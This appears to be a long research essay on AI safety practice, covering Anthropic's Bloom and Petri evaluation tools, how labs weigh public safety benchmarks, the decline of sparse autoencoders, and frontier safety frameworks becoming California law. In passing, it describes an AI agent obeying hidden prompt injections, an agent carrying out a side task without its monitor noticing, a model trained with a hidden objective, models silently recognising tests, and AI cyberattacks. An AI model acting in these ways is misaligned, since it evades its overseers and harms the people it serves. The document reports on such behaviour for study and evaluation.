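They also tested Bloom by instructing Claude models to show ten odd traits, such as flattery or excessive enthusiasm, and comparing each one with the same model without the instruction. Bloom clearly distinguished the two for nine traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model turned out to show about as often.

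In another check, the researchers scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 AI judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means exactly the same order. According to Anthropic, the correlation was only 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for the weakest judge. The researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions to correct mistakes by Claude models, which probably helped Claude. The gap between the peppy model and the ordinary one also depended on which model played out the situations. It was about 6 points with Opus 4.1 but only 1 point with GPT-5.

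The checks are useful evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour when it is present. But a model told to be peppy is easier to detect than one that hides what it is doing. The checks also didn't test whether Bloom's scores predict a model's behaviour after release, or whether another tool would predict it better.

Anthropic has named few outside users of Petri and Bloom. UK AISI used an early version of Petri to prepare its tests of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic says the institute later made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Participants in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, have also used Petri. Anthropic described what Bloom's first users were doing but did not name them.

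In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit whose founder, JJ Allaire, had created Inspect at UK AISI. Meridian Labs now develops Petri with AISI's red team, and Bloom's methods are available in a companion program. Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so others would see its results as neutral and credible. If that is right, a large company's ownership can limit the spread of a tool for judging competing models, even if its money helps at first. OpenAI did the opposite when it bought Promptfoo.

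### Is a government just another sponsor?

A strong objection is that UK AISI, as a government institute, is also a powerful sponsor, so Inspect may only show that sponsorship can work when it comes from outside the large companies. UK AISI paid people to write Inspect, used it in its own work, and had staff help CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt its sandbox software. It also tests leading models before their release, which gives organizations and people hoping to work with it a reason to use the same tools. Apollo's confidence in Inspect's developers included confidence that someone would keep maintaining the software.

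The sums could be small, however. Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests, depended on a contract between UK AISI and the charity Arcadia Impact. In September 2025 Arcadia Impact reported that it expected £53,000 for the next three months, enough for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. It had requested funding for 3. It asked donors for another $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, directed $10,000 of grant money to the project and wrote that a large funder should be giving it hundreds of thousands or millions. These figures exclude the cost of Inspect itself, which may have been much higher.

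Two governments had come to use Inspect Evals in testing AI models while its maintainers still lacked the staff to make it reliable. Users at UK AISI and CAISI told Arcadia that some tests crashed, that others failed without anyone noticing, and that they had to check the code themselves before trusting it.

Harnesses are good evidence against the strong form of the sponsorship hypothesis, that a technique needs a large company behind it. EleutherAI's harness had no such company behind it when it began to spread, Inspect spread with a government's support, and OpenAI's own harness, Evals, lost its hosted version. A weaker hypothesis, that somebody has to pay for the upkeep, fits Inspect well. But OpenAI could easily have paid to maintain Evals, so it doesn't explain why METR and Apollo gave up their own software for Inspect. Apollo's account suggests that they wanted software that did most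 of what they needed, that their partners could also use, and whose developers answered their questions.

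## Do companies rely on the public safety benchmarks they report?

Frontier labs report scores on public safety benchmarks in their system cards, but they seem to rely more on their own tests and experience when they judge a model's risks. Most of the evidence for this is about Anthropic. Giving public benchmarks less weight may be sensible, because many of them measure general ability more than safety, or give little information about harm in real use. But outsiders can rarely check a company's internal tests.

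### Who made the benchmarks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is dated 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. Its chapters on harmlessness, agents and alignment consist mainly of Anthropic's own tests, such as conversations about self-harm and an automated audit of the model's behaviour. They also contain a few public benchmarks, including these four:

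| Benchmark | What it tests | Maker | Did Anthropic make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question can't be answered from the facts given | Researchers at New York University | No |
| MASK | Whether a model under pressure asserts things it believes to be false | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | No |
| Indirect Prompt Injection | Whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads | Gray Swan | No |
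| SHADE-Arena | Whether an agent can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing | Anthropic with outside researchers | Partly |

So Anthropic contributed to one of the four. Other companies have used some of the same tests. OpenAI reported BBQ results in its 2025 system card for GPT-5, and xAI reported MASK results in its card for Grok 4, although neither company had made the test it used. This small sample suggests that a safety benchmark can become common among competitors without a frontier lab's backing. A lab may even prefer an outsider's test, since a good score on its own test would be less convincing.

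### What Anthropic's risk decisions rest on

In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recently disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a benchmark score.

Even a score in the dangerous range may not settle whether a model is safe. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful could run a covert influence campaign. The result fell within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called it inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. These objections are reasonable, but they leave the decision to Anthropic's judgement.

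In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls such decisions "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them are good. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.2 below its higher biological threshold, partly because no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it.

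Outside assessors may rely on benchmarks more than companies do, because they have less other evidence. When METR (2026) assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it had access to the model for ten working days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and scores on 212 benchmarks. The scores quickly gave METR a broad picture, but not an independent one, because Anthropic supplied them. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

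All this concerns a single company, and a system card leaves out most of what happens before a release. The company could have trained a model further because of a bad BBQ score without anyone outside knowing.

### What benchmark developers hear back

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed people who build safety benchmarks. The participants knew of several good uses for a benchmark, such as comparing models and tracking progress, but seldom learned whether anyone used theirs. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but still did not know whether any model developer had adopted it.

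The participants who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on red teaming, records of real conversations and user feedback, and changed their tests as the product changed. Only one participant regularly updated a published benchmark. The others had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, because updates were expensive and nobody seemed to want them. One participant suspected that companies publicise safety benchmarks partly for public relations.

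The study drew on five interviews with people Li and colleagues found largely through their own contacts, so it shows that some knowledgeable people work this way, but not how many do. But Hardy, Reuel and colleagues had found something similar among benchmark users in *More than Marketing?* (2025), which drew on 19 interviews. Practitioners used benchmarks as a rough sign of which model was better, but those working on products or policy often found them inadequate for real decisions. As Li and colleagues note, practitioners often build internal tests they consider more relevant and rarely share them.

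The participants also disagreed about what makes a good safety benchmark. One had organised repeated training sessions for mental health experts because even clinicians struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. Another thought such disagreement was informative, since people in different countries have different stereotypes and ideas of harm, and a benchmark should represent them all. A company that tests its own product for known customers can partly avoid this problem.

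### When a safety score measures ability

A company might also discount a public benchmark because its models' scores would have improved anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety scores follow general ability. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 general benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varies most from model to model, and used that sum as each model's capability score.

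If there were only two benchmarks and they were positively correlated, each would get a weight of 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would have a capability score of 1.41. The actual capability score used 12 benchmarks and captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

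Ren and colleagues then calculated each safety benchmark's Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, with the capability score. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the correlation is 80%. They counted anything below 40% as low. The general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

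| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Answering from the facts given | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
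| BBQ, questions without enough information | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round a model's restrictions | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues studied were closely tied to capability. A company could raise its score on one of these by training a larger model and present the gain as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. WMDP scores are tied to capability just as closely, but they get worse as models become more capable, so a company can't improve its score that way.

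A benchmark's scoring rule can matter as much as its subject. If one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, and another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%, both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration on which lower is better, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, because it also depends on accuracy. Across language models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

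BBQ shows how a company can misuse a sound benchmark. Half of its questions can't be answered from the information given. For instance, a question might describe a young man and an old man in a shop and ask which of them is bad with computers. The other half supplies the missing fact, so it tests reading comprehension. BBQ includes that half for contrast, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had cited higher scores on it as a safety result.

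When a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, a company can't credit its safety work for a better score unless it compares models of similar ability. The benchmark can still be useful, because a more capable model may really repeat fewer misconceptions. The 40% cut-off is imprecise because, with 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%.

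The models in the study are also old, with Llama 3 and Mixtral among the most capable. Some later results still fit its claim that certain kinds of safety don't automatically improve as models become more capable. Several of the same researchers later made MASK, which measures honesty separately from accuracy, and reported in 2025 that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, although it was more capable than its predecessor on most tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the finished product's safeguards, the model refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model in the comparison. However, results for individual models can't establish a correlation, and differences in training may explain them.

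### From a pass rate to harm

Even a test that separates safety from ability may reveal little about harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81%) covered only risks that researchers already understood. Only two had designs that could uncover wholly unforeseen behaviour. In 68%, the model answered a single message, whereas many real problems develop over a long conversation. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as approximate.

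The study also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly on a pass or fail rate, which counts a rude joke and a usable recipe for poison as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for those levels.

A failure rate also needs to be combined with how often the situation arises. Yu and colleagues propose the formula

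(1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They applied the formula to an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 95.1% of hateful test requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. In a public collection of real chatbot conversations, 0.14% of requests were hateful and 5.93% were sexual. Multiplying these shares by the model's failure rates gives an estimate of about 7 hateful requests and 900 sexual requests answered per 100,000 messages. The model failed about three times as often on sexual test requests as on hateful ones, but the estimate for sexual requests is about 130 times higher because they are also much more common. The paper's own table gives a figure for sexual content that is about seven times too low for its formula. The estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests, which may be wrong.

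Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave substandard replies to teenagers about suicide attempts 12.5% of the time. But they estimated that the total potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol's replies was about 14 times as high, because they put ChatGPT's share of users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A developer has records of how people use its product, so it can make such estimates far more accurately than an outsider with a public benchmark. This is a good reason for it to prefer internal tests.

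### The case for a shared standard

A serious disadvantage of internal tests is that the company chooses the questions, marks the answers and decides what to publish. One participant in Li and colleagues' study valued public benchmarks because they could be used to hold developers to account independently of the developers' own work. Public benchmarks also make it possible in principle to compare models, but Anthropic generally takes its figures for competitors' models from the competitors' own reports or from public leaderboards, so the tests may not have been run in the same way.

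A government agency, rather than a company, made shared benchmarks standard in AI. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), DARPA, the US military's research agency, struggled to tell whether the projects it funded were making progress. In the late 1980s it began to set common problems, with public data for building systems and hidden data for testing them. DARPA had the authority and the money to make this the norm.

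Freiesleben and Zezulka also set out conditions for a score to predict performance on new cases. The developer must not have trained on the test data, the test cases should be independent random samples of the cases of interest, and there must be enough of them. Public safety benchmarks often fail the first condition, because their questions end up in training data. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed considered a question valid only until someone shared it, and gave each dataset an expected expiry date. Many benchmarks also fail the second condition, because researchers write the prompts themselves instead of sampling them from real conversations.

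AILuminate is an attempt to solve the first problem with a jointly sponsored standard. Its maker, MLCommons, is an industry consortium best known for measuring how fast computers run AI. Its safety group began in 2023 with participants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), the paper on the first public version, has a hundred authors and acknowledged that benchmarks can mislead, narrow the goals of research and fail to resemble real use.

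MLCommons released AILuminate in December 2024. It covers twelve kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad specialised advice, and keeps a large set of prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. Each system gets one of five grades, based mostly on how often it gives unacceptable answers compared with a reference system. The grades make products easy to compare, but they don't measure how much harm a product does, for the reasons Yu and colleagues give.

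Backing from large companies does not seem to be enough to make a safety benchmark a default. Several of them helped to start AILuminate, yet Anthropic's September 2026 card has no section on it. The same card gives three pages to BBQ, which a university team had published years earlier.

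## Are techniques dropped when the evidence turns against them?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for interpreting a language model's internal activity, are a useful test case. Anthropic began promoting them in 2023, other large labs invested in them, and in early 2025 several comparisons found that simpler methods did better. Google DeepMind then gave SAE research lower priority, and by December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had also shifted its focus, though neither lab gave up SAEs entirely. SAEs were easier to cut back than RLHF or system cards would be, because they dominated one area of research but never became an industry default.

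### How a sparse autoencoder works

While a language model processes a word, its internal state at any stage is a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number often has no obvious meaning. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, describes a famous neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts have to share them.

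An SAE is a separate, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations as a much longer list of "features", sometimes more than 100,000, of which only a few are active at once. It then tries to reconstruct the original activations from those few. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimises:

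‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Here x is the list of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, z is the list of features, ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ is the penalty for each active feature. Some versions penalise the total size of the active features instead of their number.

Suppose the activations are only two numbers, (3, 4.2), and the SAE has three features. The "bridge" feature contributes (1, 0) per unit, "San Francisco" contributes (0, 1), and "Golden Gate Bridge" contributes (0.6, 0.8). Three units of "bridge" and 4.2 of "San Francisco" reconstruct the activations perfectly. Five units of "Golden Gate Bridge" give (3, 4), a squared error of 0.04, with only one feature. The loss is the squared error plus λ for each feature used. If λ is 0.5, the loss is 1.00 for the pair and 0.54 for the single feature, so the single feature is better. If λ is 0.01, the losses are 0.02 and 0.05,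 so the pair is better.

Both descriptions are reasonable, and the formula doesn't determine which concepts the model uses. Researchers therefore can't check an SAE against a known correct answer, and have to test whether it helps with some practical task.

SAEs are attractive mainly because they need no labelled examples. They learn their features from the activations alone, and a person or another language model then works out what each feature stands for.

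### The rise, 2023 to 2024

Jørgensen and Hansen trace SAEs to work by Ng and others in 2011. In autumn 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, most of them outside the large AI companies, applied SAEs to small language models. Anthropic did the same with a one-layer model. That model's median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater had no idea what it did. The SAE's features scored much higher.

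In May 2024 Anthropic reported finding millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers held that feature at a high value, Claude brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. OpenAI soon described a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features for GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

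Anthropic's example influenced its rivals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired one of its early progress updates, which lists scaling SAEs to larger models as one of the team's two main goals. But the team also trained its own SAEs and could see the results for itself, so it was not blindly copying Anthropic.

By the end of 2024 researchers had good evidence that SAE features were easier to interpret than neurons, and that changing a feature could change what a model wrote. They had much less evidence that SAEs were better than simpler methods at anything useful. *EIS XIII* (2024), a critique of Anthropic's May paper, criticized it for offering illustrative examples without showing that SAEs were competitive for finding and fixing faults. Some studies did use SAEs successfully on practical tasks, such as removing a bias from a classifier.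 Kantamneni and Engels (2025) observe that each of these studies examined a single example, and that some compared SAEs with alternatives more rigorously than others.

SAEs also lost a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers replaced a model's activations at one stage with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on SAEs, largely agreed. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that nobody knew how to evaluate an SAE's quality. The labs' own experts were openly discussing the method's weaknesses while their employers were investing in it.

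### The comparisons of early 2025

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well SAEs from Gemma Scope could detect a concept in a text and steer a model towards a concept. The 500 concepts for each task came from descriptions of SAE features, which should have helped the SAEs.

In the steering test, the model responded to ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. A second model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), so a low rating on any of them lowers it sharply. A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one that mentions the concept constantly but ignores the instruction gets 0.

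Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive at steering the model or at detecting concepts. The best way to steer the model was to ask it in the prompt to include the concept, and the second best was fine-tuning. One of the best detection methods was also one of the simplest. It takes the average activations for texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average for texts that don't, and measures how far a new text's activations point in the resulting direction.

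The simpler detection method needs labelled examples, but these have become very cheap. The Stanford researchers used 144 per concept, at a total cost of less than one cent. An SAE's ability to learn without labels is therefore worth little for any concept that someone can describe in words. Wu and colleagues had some interest in the outcome because they also introduced their own steering method, which did well, but they had no such stake in prompting, which did best.

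Jørgensen and Hansen later argued that *AxBench* had been unfair to SAEs because many features had poor labels. They relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". With the new labels, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but not as well as prompting. Some of the improvement probably comes from selection, since the researchers discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. They also used labelled data, and the main attraction of SAEs is that they don't need it. Their result is a good reason to doubt the size of the gap in *AxBench*, but it doesn't reverse the ranking.

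Kantamneni and Engels compared SAEs with linear probes. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of activations to decide whether a concept is present, and learns the weights from labelled examples. The researchers tested both methods in difficult conditions where they expected SAEs to have an advantage, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAEs did better on some individual datasets but worse on average under every condition.

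A tool can be useful even if it rarely outperforms the alternatives, so they also asked whether adding SAEs would help someone who already had several simple methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the conference version of the paper, reports no consistent gain. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall that promising early results kept disappearing once they found a stronger method for comparison, which discouraged them because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

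In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published their own negative results. They tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected SAEs to do well on these unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

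An ordinary linear probe instead did better than the SAE probes on unfamiliar prompts. It scored about 0.999, where the score is the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No single SAE feature could properly separate even the training prompts. Probes that combined roughly 5 to 20 features did very well on familiar prompts but worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

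Part of the reason seems to be that the SAE discarded information the probe needed. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, performance fell by only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues also thought "harmful intent" might not be made up of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might fail.

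Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They gave basic SAE research lower priority because other groups had found similar weaknesses when using SAEs for steering, probing and making models forget dangerous knowledge. These results were not all independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan had also worked on the probing paper with Kantamneni and Engels. Researchers at Anthropic, however, had found SAEs slightly better than linear probes at detecting misuse related to biology. Smith and colleagues still thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should have been easier to find cases where they did better.

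### Finding what nobody was looking for

Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests don't measure what makes SAEs useful. An SAE might reveal a concept that nobody suspected, whereas a probe can find only one that someone has thought to look for.

For example, in Google DeepMind's project, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones turned out to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by learning punctuation. The team corrected this and similar flaws before running its main tests. The corrections also helped the linear probes, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs. Kantamneni and Engels found a similar problem in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where so many of the official labels were wrong that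 a single SAE feature was about as accurate as they were.

But Kantamneni and Engels could also find such flaws without an SAE, by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest. Smith and colleagues thought this would probably have worked for them too, given more time. These cases show that SAEs can help people discover things, but not that SAEs are necessary.

Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* provides better evidence, from an experiment in March 2025. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it. Three succeeded, using techniques that included SAEs. The fourth had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the success was due to SAEs rather than the data. Anthropic has also called SAEs a promising way to study AI models of biology, where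 researchers often don't know in advance which concepts matter. The discovery argument is plausible and has some support, but it has had fewer fair tests than the claim about detection.

### From features to sentences

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) that over the previous year it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems where it could measure progress directly. Engels, one of the critics from the probing study, had joined the team by then. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one influence was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic had also helped to draw Google DeepMind into SAEs in the first place.

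Kantamneni joined Anthropic, where he became one of the lead researchers on a possible successor to SAEs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) keeps the idea of compressing and reconstructing activations but replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of the model describes the activations in words, another tries to reconstruct them from the description, and training rewards accuracy. Anthropic wrote in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that SAEs and similar tools had taught it a great deal but "don't speak for themselves", because their outputs are still complicated.

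Anthropic used the new method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested without saying so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents that used the method to investigate a deliberately misaligned model did better than agents with other tools. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but SAEs came with no comparable evidence in 2024.

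Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its priorities over the past year. It had moved from its long-standing aim of fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but translating activations into text was proving practical. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though it does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

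The update is less clearly a response to the 2025 comparisons than Google DeepMind's decision was, because Lindsey's reasons are mostly about new needs. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from reading what it writes. Recent incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, also need investigation. Anthropic might have made the change for these reasons even if SAEs had done better in the tests.

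SAE research continues on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes a new SAE variant by participants in its fellowship programme, who call SAEs "a valuable tool". Other researchers now question whether models need untangling at all. Cammarata, who works at the start-up Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples. From preliminary checks of a Qwen model, he estimates that about 90% of what neurons respond to has one main meaning when positive and negative activity are counted separately. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

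Researchers have already run the kind of comparison on plain neurons that SAEs initially lacked. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. But neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the same weakness SAEs had. Cammarata's approach may soon gain a powerful sponsor. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

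### Why the labs could change course

The history of SAEs suggests several conditions that make it easier to drop an established technique, which DiMaggio and Powell's theory leaves largely unexplained.

Critics could compare SAEs with simple alternatives such as linear probes, which take little compute to train, and prompts, which take almost no effort to write. The tests also had fairly clear right answers, unlike red-teaming exercises, where people may disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for free, so researchers at Stanford could test its SAEs without paying to train their own. A sponsor that releases its tools freely helps them spread, but also makes it easier for others to find out if they don't work well.

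Google DeepMind was also willing to publish its negative results on SAEs. The results were especially credible because the company had invested heavily in SAEs and had the expertise to use them properly, so they were hard to blame on incompetence. Publishing them may have been easier for Google DeepMind because Anthropic was the method's best-known champion. In its own announcement about twenty months later, Anthropic emphasized new opportunities more than past disappointments.

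Little outside the research teams depended on SAEs. No law required them, and customers would not have noticed if a lab had stopped using them. By contrast, labs still use RLHF despite its well-known flaws, partly because chatbots depend on it, and companies still report scores on ageing benchmarks, which let readers compare new models with old ones.

The researchers could also apply their knowledge of activations to probes, monitors and text-based explanations without leaving their teams. A specialist in a technique with no obvious successor would have more to lose by admitting that it had failed. One case isn't enough to establish which of these conditions is essential, and the most cautious reading is that labs will cut back on a research method when they have little to lose by doing so.

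## How do company practices become shared commitments and law?

A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for what it will do if its models become dangerous. Frameworks went from a non-profit's proposal to a legal requirement in California in two years, and the law that requires them also accepts a system card as one of its required reports. Lawmakers could see that competing companies could sustain both practices, but nobody had shown that either one reduces harm. The practice of having outside evaluators work inside labs is now developing in a similar way, but much faster. OpenAI's first agreements with these evaluators give them less access than its chief executive promised, but more freedom to publish than its earlier contracts did.

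### Frameworks, 2023 to 2024

METR set out the idea in September 2023, when its name was still ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer should state in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its current safeguards. A good policy would have five parts:

- Limits: the observations that would show it is unsafe to keep building more capable models.
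- Protections: the safeguards that the company needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: procedures for catching early warning signs.
- Response: readiness to pause if a model passes the limits and the safeguards can't quickly catch up.
- Accountability: ways for outsiders to check that the company keeps its word and does not rush through changes to the policy.

In one of METR's examples, a model could guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon. The developer would need safeguards that reliably stop users from getting such help, and security strong enough to keep thieves from copying the model. It could not use the model, even internally, without those safeguards. If its security were too weak, it would have to protect the model as well as it could and stop developing others with the same ability until security improved.

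METR hoped to win over both people who wanted to halt AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would stop only where tests found danger. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay from the same year, argued that campaigners for a pause lacked a coherent policy and that good frameworks were a necessary first step. METR also allowed for a developer to continue past its own limits if it considered its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

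The scheme depends on tests that catch danger early without constant false alarms, and METR admitted that the science behind such tests was "very new" and might not produce them. Even a fairly accurate test can raise many false alarms when few models are dangerous. Suppose 50 models in 1,000 have a dangerous ability, and a test detects 90% of those but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag 45 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the alarms would be false, and the test would miss five dangerous models.

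Anthropic published the first company framework that same month, with four "AI Safety Levels", according to AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. METR had been consulting several parties, and its proposal pointed readers to an Anthropic blog post on the subject, so the idea did not simply pass from the non-profit to the company. The proposal also cited a British minister and a California state senator, so politicians were interested from the start. METR credited much of the design to Paul Christiano, who had also worked on the 2017 study that launched modern RLHF.

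OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded risks from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish similar frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds.

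None of these steps was based on a comparison showing that labs with frameworks cause less harm than labs without them. Such a comparison would be hard to make because the harms are rare and catastrophic, and the first labs to write frameworks were probably more cautious to begin with. Researchers could have tested smaller claims, such as whether a lab's evaluations find a dangerous ability before its users do, but governments and companies acted without waiting for those tests.

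The best evidence came later, and it is more about what companies do than what harm they prevent. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. So a framework can lead a company to add safeguards before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous. But the company still chooses the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, which is what worried Mowshowitz about Anthropic's biology tests.

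### What California took over

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, went well beyond what labs were doing. It would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of experts for recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the bill that followed, SB 53, as "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

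California's *SB 53* applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework's required contents match METR's proposal fairly closely.

| Part of METR's 2023 proposal | What a large developer must do under SB 53 |
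|---|---|
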